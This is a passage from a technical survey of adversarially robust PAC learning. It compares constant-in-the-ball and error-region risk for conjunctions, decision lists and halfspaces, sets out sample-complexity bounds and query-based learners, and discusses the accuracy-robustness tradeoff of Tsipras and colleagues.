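- If h(x) = 1, the attacker can move x′ to x with one flip. The output is then 1 although the label of x′ is 0, so x′ counts towards the risk.

A hypothesis can therefore avoid an error on a positive string only by making one on its negative partner. Both strings are equally likely under the uniform distribution, and a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings have label 1, so every hypothesis has a risk of at least 2^(−k). The constant hypothesis 0 has exactly this risk.

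A larger budget ρ does not change the constant's risk, but it raises the target's risk, which reaches 1 when ρ = k because the attacker can then change the label of any string.

The same pattern appears within the class of conjunctions. An attacker can make any non-empty conjunction fail on a positive string by flipping one of the conjunction's bits to 0, so every such hypothesis fails on all positive strings. On a negative string, the hypothesis withstands the attack if more than ρ of the bits it includes are 0. Including more bits therefore improves a conjunction's score, whether or not those bits belong to the target. With n = 100 and ρ = 10, the conjunction of all 100 bits is practically as good as the constant hypothesis. In the experiment by Diochnos and colleagues, elimination returned this same conjunction when the target was long.

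### Two meanings of "learnable"

Whether conjunctions are easy to learn under constant-in-the-ball risk depends on what the learner has to achieve.

In agnostic learning, the learner must come within ε of the lowest achievable risk. Here it can output 0 without seeing any examples and have zero excess risk.

Gourdeau and colleagues instead require a risk of at most ε, for every ε and every target in the class. No learner can meet this requirement under constant-in-the-ball risk, even with unlimited data and an attacker who flips only one bit. When the target equals one input bit, every function has a risk of at least 1/2. The minimum is 1/4 for a conjunction of two bits and 1/8 for a conjunction of three.

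Suppose the learner must reach ε = 0.01. Whatever sample it sees, the constant 0 is good enough for targets of seven bits or more, since 2⁻⁷ is below 0.01, and no hypothesis is good enough for targets of six bits or fewer.

This conclusion is specific to the uniform distribution, where every string occurs and positive strings always have negative neighbours. If the inputs that occur are far apart, as in the earlier example where every feature appears three times, constant-in-the-ball risk can be low for a good hypothesis and high for a constant one, so examples can help the learner choose between them.

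### Two targets behind one sample

Under error-region risk the target always scores zero, so the two meanings of "learnable" coincide, and the learner has to find something close to the target. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that polynomially many examples are not enough when ρ grows faster than log n. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* sharpened this in 2022 to a bound that is exponential in ρ. The proof uses two long conjunctions that look the same to the learner:

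1. Choose conjunctions c₁ and c₂ of 2ρ bits each, with no bit in common. This needs n ≥ 4ρ.
2. Each conjunction outputs 1 on a fraction 4^(−ρ) of strings. Since they use different bits, their outputs are independent, and the probability that both output 0 on all m examples is (1 − 4^(−ρ))^(2m). This is at least 1/2 for m up to about 0.35 · 4^ρ. On such a sample every label is 0 whichever conjunction is the target, so the learner returns the same h for both.
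3. The two conjunctions nevertheless have a high error-region risk R(c₁, c₂) against each other. Take a string on which c₁ outputs 0 and at least half of the bits of c₂ are 1. The attacker turns the remaining bits of c₂ into ones, using at most ρ flips. Now c₂ outputs 1. None of the flips touched the bits of c₁, so it still outputs 0. Such strings have probability at least (1 − 4^(−ρ))/2, which is close to 1/2.
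4. By the triangle inequality, h has a risk of at least about 1/4 for one of the two targets. At least half of all samples give no positive example of either conjunction. For one of the two targets, the learner therefore ends up with a risk of about 1/4 or more on at least a quarter of all samples.

For every constant κ below 2, the number 0.35 · 4^ρ exceeds 2^(κρ) once ρ is large enough. Gourdeau works out that the bound 2^ρ holds from ρ = 2 and the bound 2^(1.7ρ) from ρ = 6.

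The proof does not limit the learner's computing time or the kind of hypothesis it may return. It also holds for any larger class, because such a class still contains c₁ and c₂. Halfspaces are one example, since a conjunction of k bits outputs 1 exactly when those bits add up to at least k. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) proves lower bounds of 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries for learning conjunctions, even when the learner may also ask for the labels of strings close to its examples.

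### One hundred bits and twenty flips

Let n = 100, ρ = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Without an attacker, the bound for elimination gives about 720 examples.

For error-region risk, the two hidden conjunctions have 40 bits each. With about 3.8 × 10¹¹ examples, there is still an even chance that the sample contains no positive example of either. The exact flip count from the previous section gives R(c₁, c₂) ≈ 0.81, which is higher than the bound in step 3 because the attacker can also satisfy c₁ and leave c₂ unsatisfied. Every learner with this many examples therefore has a risk of at least 0.40, well above an ε of 0.1, for one of the two targets on at least a quarter of its samples.

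For constant-in-the-ball risk, about 14,600 examples are enough to estimate the risk of every monotone conjunction at once. There are 2^100 of them, and Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are accurate to within γ once

m ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2γ²).

With γ = 0.05, the formula gives 14,600 examples. A learner that picks the conjunction with the lowest estimated risk then has a true risk within 0.1 of the best conjunction's, because each estimate is off by at most 0.05. The number of examples doesn't depend on ρ or the distribution. The estimates are also easy to compute, because for each example the learner only has to check the label and count the zeros among the bits that the conjunction uses.

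On the same data, a learner can achieve low constant-in-the-ball risk but high error-region risk. Suppose the target is a conjunction of 40 of the 100 bits. A sample of 14,600 uniform examples will almost certainly include no positive one, and the conjunction of all 100 bits will have a constant-in-the-ball risk estimated at zero and truly below one in a billion. Its error-region risk is about 0.56, because on more than half of all strings the attacker can satisfy the target with at most 20 flips while the other 60 bits keep the hypothesis at 0.

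### Why twenty flips are enough

The 2019 lower bound from concentration of measure was much weaker at small budgets than the argument with two conjunctions. On strings of 10,000 bits, it required a budget of 400 flips to show that 2 × 10¹¹ examples are not enough. The two-conjunction argument shows that an even larger number is not enough at a budget of ρ = 20, for strings of 80 bits or more.

The concentration argument has to cover error regions of every shape, including Hamming balls, which grow most slowly, while the conjunction argument uses a region that grows quickly. If the target is c₂ and the learner returns the constant 0, the error region is the set of strings on which all 2ρ bits of c₂ are 1. This region contains only a 4^(−ρ) fraction of all strings, but more than half of all strings have at most ρ zeros among those bits, so ρ flips are enough to move them into it. The length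 n does not matter because the attacker only has to deal with 2ρ bits.

The stronger bound applies only to classes that contain the long conjunctions. It exceeds the linear number of examples that ordinary learning requires once ρ is somewhat larger than half of log₂ n, which is about 3.3 flips for n = 100 and 6.6 for n = 10,000.

### Distributions without sharp jumps

If the budget grows only as fast as log n, the exponential bound becomes a polynomial in n. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that learning is possible in this case for a family of distributions that includes the uniform one.

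A distribution D on bit strings is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by a factor of at most α:

D(x)/D(x′) ≤ α whenever x and x′ differ in exactly one bit.

Each bit is 1 with probability between 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α), whatever the other bits are. For α = 3 these limits are 1/4 and 3/4, and for α = 1 the distribution is uniform. Independent bits with probabilities inside the limits satisfy the definition, and so do bits that depend on each other moderately. Gourdeau says no realistic model should treat height and weight as independent.

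The log-Lipschitz definition rules out the distributions behind the earlier impossibility results. It gives every string positive probability, so two bits cannot always be equal. Gourdeau argues that this is reasonable, because a string in which two copies of the same feature disagree may not describe anything, and testing a learner on it would be unfair. The distribution that put almost all its weight around one string, with η = 10⁻⁹, is log-Lipschitz only for an α of about a billion. The guarantee treats α as a fixed constant and is useless when α is that large.

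### Short targets and long targets

The ordinary elimination algorithm achieves the guarantee with a larger sample. The smallest probability with which a bit can take a given value is p = 1/(1 + α), and the target has l bits. The proof treats short and long targets separately.

The algorithm finds a short target exactly. A positive example that removes a given superfluous bit fixes the values of l + 1 bits, so it has probability at least p^(l+1). After

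m ≥ ln(n/δ) / p^(l+1)

examples, the probability that a particular superfluous bit survives is at most δ/n, and the probability that any survives is at most δ. The hypothesis then equals the target, and its error-region risk is 0 for every budget. If l is of order log n, this number of examples is polynomial in n.

A long target keeps the risk low even if the algorithm never finds it. As before, h can output 1 only where c does, so an error requires a string with true label 1. To reach one, the attacker has to turn every zero among the target's bits into a one. On average there are at least pl such zeros. If l is at least 2ρ/p, the budget is at most half that average. If l is also at least (8/p²) · ln(1/ε), a concentration inequality for dependent bits (Azuma–Hoeffding) shows that the number of zeros exceeds the budget with probability at least 1 − ε. When it does, c and h both output 0 throughout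 the ball, so the risk is at most ε.

For fixed ε and α and a budget of order log n, the boundary between short and long targets lies at a length of order log n. One polynomial sample size therefore covers both cases, and the learner does not need to determine which one applies. For long targets, the learner is robust without having identified the target, so low error-region risk does not always require exact learning.

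The general proof has poor constants. Under the uniform distribution with ε = 0.1, it treats only targets of about 74 bits or more as long, and for n = 100 and δ = 0.05 it requires more than 10²³ examples. An exact calculation gives much smaller numbers. At ρ = 3, a uniform string has at most three zeros among 12 given bits with probability 0.073, which is below ε, so targets of 12 bits or more are already safe. Elimination finds targets of up to 11 bits from 2¹² · ln(2,000), or about 31,000, examples.

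The table shows the results of this calculation for other budgets, with n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, alongside the lower bound.

| Budget ρ | Too few examples for any learner | Enough examples for elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 970 |
| 3 | 22 | 31,000 |
| 5 | 350 | 1 million |
| 10 | 360,000 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 20 | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The lower bound is too weak to be interesting at small budgets, and the two bounds stay several orders of magnitude apart throughout the table, but both grow exponentially. Each additional flip multiplies the lower bound by four and, between 10 and 20 flips, the upper bound by about five.

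### The logarithmic threshold

Gourdeau calls a budget function a robustness threshold if polynomially many examples are enough at that budget, but no polynomial number is enough at any budget that grows faster. For monotone conjunctions, the threshold is log n under log-Lipschitz distributions, including the uniform distribution.

When the budget ρ is a constant multiple of log₂ n, the lower bound is a polynomial in n, and the constant determines its degree. The bound is about 0.35 · n² for ρ = log₂ n and about 0.35 · n⁴ for ρ = 2 · log₂ n. For ρ = (log₂ n)², it grows faster than any polynomial. With strings of 1,024 bits, this last budget allows 100 flips, less than a tenth of the string, and the lower bound is about 10⁶⁰ examples.

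Parities have no such threshold, even though every string lies next to the boundary of a parity. Two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so under the uniform distribution each example rules out any given wrong candidate with probability 1/2. With n = 100, 105 examples are enough to identify the target with probability above 95 per cent, and a learner that has found the target is robust to an adversary with any budget. Under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, two different parities still disagree with probability at least 1/(1 + α), so the same argument applies.

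The same goes for majorities, which output 1 when more than half of an odd number of chosen bits are 1. Under the uniform distribution, an irrelevant bit agrees with the label half of the time, and a chosen bit agrees slightly more often (at least about 54 per cent of the time for n = 100). The learner estimates this agreement for each bit and keeps the bits whose agreement is clearly above half. Gourdeau shows that on the order of n · log(n/δ) examples are enough to find the majority exactly.

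Conjunctions are harder because two different ones can agree on almost every input. Long conjunctions rarely output 1, so the sample seldom includes inputs on which two of them differ, but an attacker can target those inputs directly.

### Decision lists

A decision list is a sequence of rules that a classifier tries in order, such as "if x₁ and not x₄, output 1; otherwise, if x₂, output 0; otherwise, output 1". In a k-decision list, each condition is a conjunction of at most k bits or negated bits. Every monotone conjunction is a 1-decision list that checks each required bit in turn, outputs 0 if that bit is 0, and outputs 1 if all of them are 1.

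Decision lists include the conjunctions, so no polynomial sample is enough for decision lists either when the budget grows faster than log n. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* proves that, for every fixed k, polynomially many examples are enough for k-decision lists when the budget is log n and the distribution is log-Lipschitz. The learner again runs an ordinary algorithm, Rivest's from 1987, with a much smaller target error than the final risk requires.

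For k = 1 the proof resembles the one for conjunctions. If a string triggers one of the first d rules in each list, at most 2d bits determine which rules it triggers. If the target and the hypothesis disagreed on such a string, they would disagree on every string with the same values in those bits, and the error would be at least p^(2d). So if the error is smaller, the two lists agree on all such strings. The attacker can then succeed only by pushing an input past the first d rules of one of the lists, which requires setting d particular bits so that all d conditions fail. For large enough d, the attacker is as unlikely to do this as to satisfy a long conjunction.

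The standard way to go from k = 1 to larger k is to create a new feature for every condition and then learn a 1-decision list over the new features. Gourdeau points out that this fails with an attacker, because one original bit occurs in many conditions. Flipping log n original bits can change on the order of n new features, far more than the logarithmic number that the proof for k = 1 can handle.

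The general proof therefore works with the error region directly. The strings that trigger a particular rule in the target and a particular rule in the hypothesis are those that satisfy a k-CNF formula, which joins clauses by "and", where each clause joins at most k bits or negated bits by "or". The error region is a union of sets of this kind. What the proof needs is that a k-CNF formula with a small enough probability of being true also has few strings within log n flips of a string that makes it true. It collects as many clauses as it can that share no bits with each other:

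- If it finds many, then a typical string makes more of them false than the attacker can repair, since each flip can repair only one of these clauses.
- If it finds few, it considers every possible assignment to the bits they contain. Each remaining clause has at least one bit in common with the collection, or it would have been part of it. Once that bit has a fixed value, the clause is either true or shorter. The formula splits into polynomially many formulas with at most k − 1 bits per clause, and the proof repeats the argument on each.

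The resulting sample sizes are polynomial, but their degree in 1/ε is of order 8^k · (1 + α)^(2k²), which for k = 3 and the uniform distribution is about 134 million before any constant factor. For monotone decision lists, whose conditions contain no negations, Gourdeau separately proves a bound with degree of order k²(1 + α)², or 36 in the same case. The authors list better bounds as an open problem and suggest an algorithm that takes robustness into account during learning. The lower bound also leaves a gap, since it does not depend on k, α or ε.

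Gourdeau proves that a decision tree has low error-region risk against log n flips whenever its ordinary error is below a certain polynomial in the size of the trees, 1/n and ε. This would turn any efficient learner for decision trees into a robust one, but nobody knows an efficient learner for the general class. One does exist for monotone decision trees under the uniform distribution, so the result applies to them.

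### Halfspaces and the general question

The table collects the largest budgets for which polynomially many examples are enough under error-region risk.

| Class | Distributions | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | all | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | log-Lipschitz | order log n |
| k-decision lists, for fixed k | log-Lipschitz | order log n |
| Parities | log-Lipschitz | n |
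| Majorities | uniform | n |
| Halfspaces | log-Lipschitz | at most order log n |

Halfspaces are the most important unsettled case, because they are the building blocks of neural networks. They include both conjunctions, which are hard to learn at budgets beyond log n, and majorities, which are learnable at every budget. The hardness of conjunctions gives the upper limit for halfspaces in the table. Gourdeau sees no evidence that the true threshold is lower, but has no proof that halfspaces are learnable at log n.

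She also asks whether an algorithm that learns a class from polynomially many examples without an attacker always learns that class against log n flips under the uniform distribution. All the classes studied so far suggest that it does. One obvious approach to a general proof starts by writing each function on bit strings as a weighted sum of parities, since the ordinary error between two functions is small when their weights are close. The calculation that connects the weights to the error, an early step in this approach, no longer works under error-region risk, because the attacker chooses the worst string in each ball before the average over inputs is taken.

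More recent work on halfspaces has mostly dealt with other problems. Chandrasekaran (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, learns them under the uniform distribution on bit strings, but "robustly" there means that an adversary corrupts part of the training data, not the test inputs. Lange and Vasilyan's 2025 review of results for particular distributions lists the algorithm for conjunctions against O(log n) flips and a proper learner for halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution, but no counterpart for halfspaces on bit strings. The threshold for halfspaces still appears to be open.

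## What a learner must know to meet the error-region definition

A learner may need hundreds of billions of random examples to learn monotone conjunctions with low error-region risk against an adversary who can flip 20 bits. Each example gives the label of one string, but success depends on the labels of all the strings within 20 flips of it. A learner that can ask for the missing labels sometimes needs far fewer examples.

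### One sample, two possible losses

In the elimination algorithm's earlier run on five-bit strings, only two monotone conjunctions fit the five examples, x₁ ∧ x₃ and x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅. The algorithm returned h = x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅. The table shows whether an attacker who can flip one bit succeeds against h on each example.

| Example | Label | Error-region attack if c = x₁ ∧ x₃ | Error-region attack if c = x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ | Constant-in-the-ball attack |
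|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11101 | 1 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 01111 | 0 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 11011 | 0 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 10111 | 1 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 00110 | 0 | succeeds | fails | fails |

The empirical constant-in-the-ball risk of h is 4/5 for either target, and the learner can compute it. The empirical error-region risk is 3/5 for one target and 0 for the other. Both targets fit the sample, so the sample does not determine the error-region risk of h, even on its own points. The label of 11100, which is one bit flip away from the first example, would determine which value is correct.

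The learner therefore cannot minimise empirical error-region risk from the sample alone. The target hypothesis always has an empirical error-region risk of 0, but the learner cannot recognise it. The algorithms for conjunctions and decision lists avoid the problem by taking enough examples to make the ordinary error so small that the error-region risk is small too.

Whether the loss can be computed also depends on the type of input. On bit strings every ball is finite, so a learner that knew all the labels in it could check them one by one. If the inputs are vectors of rational numbers, a program can list the points of the ball and compare h with c at each. It will eventually find a disagreement if one exists, but otherwise it will never stop. Real vectors cannot be listed. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that on real inputs it is unclear how to evaluate the constant-in-the-ball loss either,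 and that any solution has to use special properties of the functions, such as a large margin. For a single halfspace, for example, a program only has to compute the distance from x to the hyperplane.

### Asking for any label

In a membership query, the learner chooses a string and receives its true label. If it may choose any string, the n strings with a single 0 identify a monotone target exactly, just as they reveal h to an attacker. For the target x₁ ∧ x₃, the labels show that it requires the first and third bits:

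| Query | 01111 | 10111 | 11011 | 11101 | 11110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The learner returns the target itself, so its error-region risk is 0 for every distribution and every budget. With n = 100 and ρ = 20, it needs 100 queries, while 3.8 × 10¹¹ random examples are too few. A learner can identify a parity just as easily by querying each string that contains a single 1.

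However, somebody has to answer these queries. If each bit records whether a certain word occurs in a message, that person must decide whether a message that contains every word in the vocabulary except one is spam. Baum and Lang found in 1992 that people often could not make sense of the handwritten characters a query algorithm gave them to label.

### Asking for labels near the sample

Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade proposed local membership queries in 2013 as a more realistic alternative. The learner may query only the labels of strings within distance λ of an example in its sample. They showed that, under assumptions about the distribution, these queries make it possible to learn several classes that are hard to learn from random examples alone.

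Local membership queries help much less against an attacker. As noted earlier, *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* proves exponential lower bounds for conjunctions even when the learner can use them. The distribution in this result is uniform, and the conjunctions may contain negated bits. The proof counts how little each label reveals:

1. Choose two sets of 2ρ bits with no bit in common. A conjunction that uses every bit of one set, plain or negated, outputs 1 on exactly one pattern of those bits. There are 4^ρ patterns, and so 4^ρ such conjunctions for each set.
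2. A string shows only one pattern on each set. If its label is 0, the learner can exclude at most one conjunction per set.
3. Form all pairs that take one conjunction from each set. With ρ = 20, the labels from 2²⁰ examples and 2¹⁹ queries exclude at most about three pairs in a million.
4. If the target comes from a random pair, the learner therefore almost always sees nothing but zeros, and cannot tell which member of the pair is the target. The two members have an error-region risk of nearly 1/2 or more against each other, so by the triangle inequality the learner has a risk of about 1/4 or more for one of them.

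This count does not depend on the distance λ, so the bound holds even if the learner may ask about any string. The bound is consistent with the n-query method, which requires knowing a string with label 1 in advance. For a monotone conjunction, the string of all ones always has label 1. If the conjunction can include negated bits, the learner must first find a string with label 1, and such strings are extremely rare when the conjunction is long.

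The argument fails for monotone conjunctions because only one of them uses all the bits of a given set. The paper leaves open whether a learner can learn them with far fewer than 2^ρ local membership queries.

### Asking whether a whole ball is correct

The same paper introduces a stronger question, the local equivalence query. The learner submits its current hypothesis h and an example x from its sample, and receives either confirmation that h and c agree on every string within distance λ of x or a counterexample, a string z in that ball with h(z) ≠ c(z). When λ = ρ, the answer gives the error-region loss of h at x, which the sample could not supply. When λ = n, the ball is the whole space, and the question becomes the equivalence query that Dana Angluin introduced in 1987.

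Gourdeau compares the two kinds of local query on singletons, which are functions that output 1 on exactly one string. For n = 100 and ρ = 10, a ball holds about 2 × 10¹³ strings, and a learner that asks for one label at a time may have to query most of them to find the positive string. A learner with local equivalence queries submits the constant 0 function and, if the positive string lies in the ball, receives that string as a counterexample.

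In ordinary PAC learning, a learner with random examples does not need equivalence queries, because it can test a hypothesis on fresh examples and treat any mistake as a counterexample. Fresh examples cannot replace local equivalence queries this way, because the errors may lie on strings that the distribution almost never produces.

### The query radius has to match the budget

If λ is even one bit smaller than ρ, no learner can succeed under every distribution, however many queries it makes. Suppose the distribution always produces the string of all zeros, and the target is either the conjunction of the first ρ bits or the conjunction of the first ρ + 1 bits. Within distance λ of the all-zeros string, at most ρ − 1 bits are 1, so both conjunctions output 0 and every query gets the same answer for both targets. But the attacker can change ρ bits, so it can set the first ρ bits to 1. On that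 string the shorter conjunction outputs 1 and the longer one outputs 0, so they have an error-region risk of 1 against each other. Every hypothesis therefore has a risk of at least 1/2 for one of the two targets.

The argument also covers other classes that contain two functions which agree throughout a ball of radius λ but differ somewhere else. Moving the centre of the ball one flip at a time towards a point where they differ eventually gives a ball of radius λ that just misses the region of disagreement. An attacker with a budget larger than λ can reach that region from the new centre.

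When λ = ρ, learning is possible under every distribution, although Gourdeau and colleagues had ruled this out for learners with random examples only. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw m labelled examples and choose a starting hypothesis.
2. Go through the examples, and for each one ask whether the hypothesis agrees with the target on the ball of radius ρ.
3. If the answer is a counterexample z, update the hypothesis. The true label of z is known, because it is the opposite of the label the hypothesis gave. Then go through the examples again.
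4. Stop when the answers confirm the hypothesis on all m balls.

The final hypothesis has an empirical error-region risk of 0. If the learner chooses it from a finite class H,

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough. The proof is the one for the elimination algorithm, except that a hypothesis now has to agree with the target on a whole ball around each example. For infinite classes, ln |H| gives way to a VC dimension, computed for the sets of inputs on which an attack against some hypothesis succeeds. Neither the budget nor the distribution appears in the formula for finite classes.

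### Counting the queries

The number of queries depends on how often the learner has to change its hypothesis. In online learning, a learner predicts the labels of inputs one at a time and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. Its mistake bound M is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of inputs labeled by some target in the class. Each counterexample from a local equivalence query is one such mistake, so an online learner receives at most M counterexamples. It makes at most m queries before each counterexample and at most m after the last one, so the total is about m·M. The smallest possible M is the Littlestone dimension of the class, but the algorithm that achieves it is usually too slow to run.

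For conjunctions, the elimination algorithm does much better. In the monotone case, it starts with all n bits and never deletes one that the target requires. So on any counterexample z, the target outputs 1 and h outputs 0, and the learner deletes every bit that is 0 in z. In the five-bit run above, a query about the ball around 11101 returns 11100. The learner then deletes x₅, which makes the hypothesis equal to the target.

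Each counterexample removes at least one bit from the hypothesis, so there are at most n counterexamples. Once the hypothesis agrees with the target on a ball, later deletions preserve that agreement. A deletion can only make the hypothesis output 1 on more strings, and because the hypothesis still contains every bit of the target, it outputs 1 only where the target does. A later hypothesis therefore lies between the old one and the target, so it agrees with both on any ball where those two agree.

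The learner never has to query a confirmed ball again, so it needs at most m + n queries, or m + 2n if bits can be negated. For n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 720 examples and 820 queries, and these numbers hold for every distribution and every budget.

### Halfspaces and limited precision

For halfspaces on bit strings, *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* uses Winnow, an online algorithm from 1988. If the weights are integers and their absolute values plus the threshold total at most W, Winnow makes on the order of W²·log n mistakes. The number of queries is this mistake bound times m, where m is of order (n + min(n, W)·log(W + n) + log(1/δ))/ε.

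For real vectors perturbed within a Euclidean ball, on the order of (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, but no finite number of queries is enough, even for learning a threshold on the interval from 0 to 1. Whatever the learner guesses, the next counterexample can leave half of the remaining range of thresholds possible. This can continue forever, with each counterexample needing one more binary digit than the last.

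Real attackers cannot use unlimited digits, so the paper also considers an attacker of precision τ, who may use z only if h and c are each constant on the ball of radius τ around z and disagree there. For thresholds between 0 and 10 with τ = 0.1, an optimal learner then makes at most five mistakes. For halfspaces, the Perceptron algorithm makes at most B²/τ² mistakes if all altered inputs have length at most B. With B = 10 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 10,000.

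Limited precision can also make the task trivial. Flipping any bit changes a parity's value, so on bit strings with τ ≥ 1 this attacker has no valid counterexample against a parity, and the learner only has to solve the ordinary learning problem.

### Who could answer the queries?

The paper suggests simulating an attacker who searches the ball for errors, which would make the algorithm a form of adversarial training. Adversarial training usually gives each altered copy the label of the original, so it needs no new labels, but an attacker simulated for error-region risk has to know the true label of each altered input. People could label the inputs that a search program proposes, and each mistake they found would be a valid counterexample. However, the guarantee also depends on confirming when the ball contains no errors, and a search that finds none does not prove this.

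Under constant-in-the-ball risk, the learner already has all the labels it needs. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues studied a similar oracle that returns some z in the ball with h(z) ≠ c(x). This oracle helps when searching the ball is too slow or when the learner does not know which alterations are permitted. Each counterexample z gets the label of x, which may be wrong for z.

### When computation is the obstacle

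Even a learner with enough information may need too much computing time. Gourdeau and colleagues show how to turn any class that is computationally hard to learn into a problem that is easy without an attacker and hard with one. For a budget of k flips, they rewrite each input x in two steps:

1. Repeat every bit 2k + 1 times.
2. Append the true label c(x) as a last bit.

For example, if k = 1 and the original target c returns the first bit, the input 10 becomes 111 000 1. The new target ignores the last bit, takes the majority in each block, and applies c to the result.

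Without an attacker, a learner can output the last bit. An attacker can flip that bit, so a robust learner has to work out the label from the blocks, which means solving the original problem. Suppose an efficient robust learner exists. We know the labels of ordinary examples of c, so we can rewrite the examples and run the robust learner on them to get a hypothesis h′. For a new input x, we do not know the last bit, so we set it to 0. This input is at most one flip away from the correct rewriting, and h′ withstands k flips, so h′ still gives the right label except with probability ε. We have then learned c efficiently, which contradicts the assumption that c is hard.

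The reduction works under both constant-in-the-ball and error-region risk because k flips cannot change the majority in a block of 2k + 1 equal bits. The new target is therefore constant on the ball around every input that occurs, so its boundary mass is 0 and the two risks are equal.

The obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of examples. With unlimited computing time, (ln |C| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor, are enough to learn a finite class C for any k. Bubeck and colleagues had earlier hidden the label in the input, but their proofs relied on cryptographic assumptions or on a restricted model of learning. The newer proof requires only that some class is hard to learn, and it also applies to learners with membership queries if that class is hard for them too.

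The construction is artificial, and the attacker controls only a small part of the input. With n = 100 and k = 10, the rewritten string has 2,101 bits, and the attacker may flip ten of them. Using an error-correcting code instead of repeated bits can raise this share.

### Problems that no program can learn

When there are infinitely many inputs, there may be no program that learns robustly, however slow, even under constant-in-the-ball risk. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, construct a class that a program can learn when there is no attacker. A program can also decide whether any given alteration is permitted, and a finite number of examples is enough for robust learning if the learner may be any mathematical function. Yet no program can learn the class robustly in the agnostic setting, even improperly.

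Their inputs are whole numbers, and the odd numbers stand for the entries in a list of all mathematical proofs. For each logical formula there is a distribution on three even numbers, here called P, Q and R:

| Input | Label | Probability | Permitted alterations besides the input itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1/2 | every odd number |
| Q | 1 | 1/6 | none |
| R | 0 | 1/3 | Q, and every odd number that stands for a proof of the formula |

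Since R can become Q, every hypothesis fails on Q or R. If the formula has no proof, the best hypothesis gives Q the label 0 and fails only on Q, with a risk of 1/6. If the formula has a proof, some odd number is a permitted alteration of both P and R, which have different labels. The best hypothesis then gives Q the label 1 and fails only on R, with a risk of 1/3. In either case, giving Q the wrong label leads to a risk at least 1/6 above the minimum.

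We could therefore use a program that learned this class to within 1/7 of the best risk to decide whether the formula has a proof. We would run it on every possible sample of the required size and take a majority vote, weighted by probability, on the label of Q. Church proved that no program can decide this for all formulas.

Whether the loss is computable does not determine whether a program can learn the class. In one of their examples, the loss of some hypotheses is uncomputable, but a program can still learn by ignoring them, because hypotheses with a computable loss always do at least as well. In another, a program can compute the loss of every hypothesis on every example, but no program can properly learn the class in the agnostic setting or always find the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk. Montasser and colleagues' reduction from agnostic to realizable learning assumes that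 the learner can find this hypothesis.

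## Definitions that count only label-preserving changes

Networks trained to resist small changes to photographs are often less accurate on unaltered ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that better training cannot always avoid this loss, because in some problems every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack. Their proof compares the classifier's output with the label of the original input, even when the change turns that input into a typical member of the other class. Several researchers have replied that such changes should not count as attacks.

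### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues construct, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has d + 1 features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p = 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches y only about 51 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.87 per cent of the time.

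An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This shifts their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the sign of their average is wrong 99.87 per cent of the time. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right on 95 per cent of inputs, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier avoids this choice. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy, which is 1 minus its constant-in-the-ball risk, is at most

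δ·p/(1 − p) = 19δ.

A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent.

The bound follows from comparing attacked inputs with unaltered ones. After the shift, the weak features have the same distribution as under the label −y. An attacked input whose first feature equals y therefore looks like an unaltered input with label −y whose first feature is wrong, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Such inputs make up 95 per cent of attacked inputs, but their lookalikes make up only 5 per cent of unaltered ones, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. For the remaining inputs the proportions are reversed, and each point of ordinary error allows at most 1/19 of a point.

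More data does not help, because the argument concerns the distribution itself. In image experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they trained on the full data sets.

### The objection

Labels in this problem are random, so there is no target function. The natural substitute is the optimal classifier, which outputs the more probable label given all the features. With the numbers above, the attacker's shift reverses the more probable label on about 99 per cent of inputs. The optimal classifier therefore changes its output on those inputs, which counts as a failure under the constant-in-the-ball definition.

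In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) call the theoretical argument questionable for this reason. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) add that people classify images both accurately and robustly, so the two goals must be compatible for that task. Tsipras and colleagues had already considered this point, noting that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

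### Label-preserving risk

Suggala and colleagues count an alteration only if a reference classifier, for example a person, gives the original and the altered input the same label. With the target c as the reference, this gives

label-preserving risk of h = Pr[c(z) = c(x) and h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B(x)], with x drawn from D.

Their own formula leaves out inputs that h already mislabels, which they treat as ordinary errors. The risk defined here equals the ordinary error plus their adversarial risk.

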